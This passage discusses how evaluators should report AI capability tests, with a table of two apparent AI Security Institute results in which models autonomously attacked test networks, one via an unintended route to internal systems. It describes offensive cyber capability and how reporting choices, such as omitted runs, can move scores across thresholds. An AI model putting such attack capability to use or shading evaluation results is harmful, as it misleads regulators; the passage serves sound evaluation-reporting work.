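A government or developer can't judge whether a score supports a threshold decision without knowing how the testers got the score. For a relayed run, the most important detail is whether the person could execute commands, refuse them, correct them, or suggest ideas. Testers should also report how many times the person intervened and what they did each time, because ten restarts of a frozen program are very different from ten hints.

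Testers should report the harness's name and version, the tools it offered, its stopping rules, and the budget in hours, tokens and money. They should also say if the model was still making progress when the budget ran out. AISI did this for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, reporting that the model was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

Here are parts of such a record for AISI's two best-known results:

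| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Solved | 3 of 10 runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| Human role | None during the attack | None during the attack |
| Budget | Up to 100 million tokens | Median use of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours, $168 |
| Starting point | Access to the network | Access to the network, plus an unintended route to internal systems |
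| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Defences | Weak, with nobody responding | Hardened, with automated protection but nobody responding |

Testers should also list the runs they left out. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the result for "every completed run", so one or more runs may not have finished. For GPT-6 Astra, the difference between 11 of 11 and 11 of 12 matters little. But in a relayed test with only three runs, leaving out one that a tired operator abandoned could move the score across a threshold.
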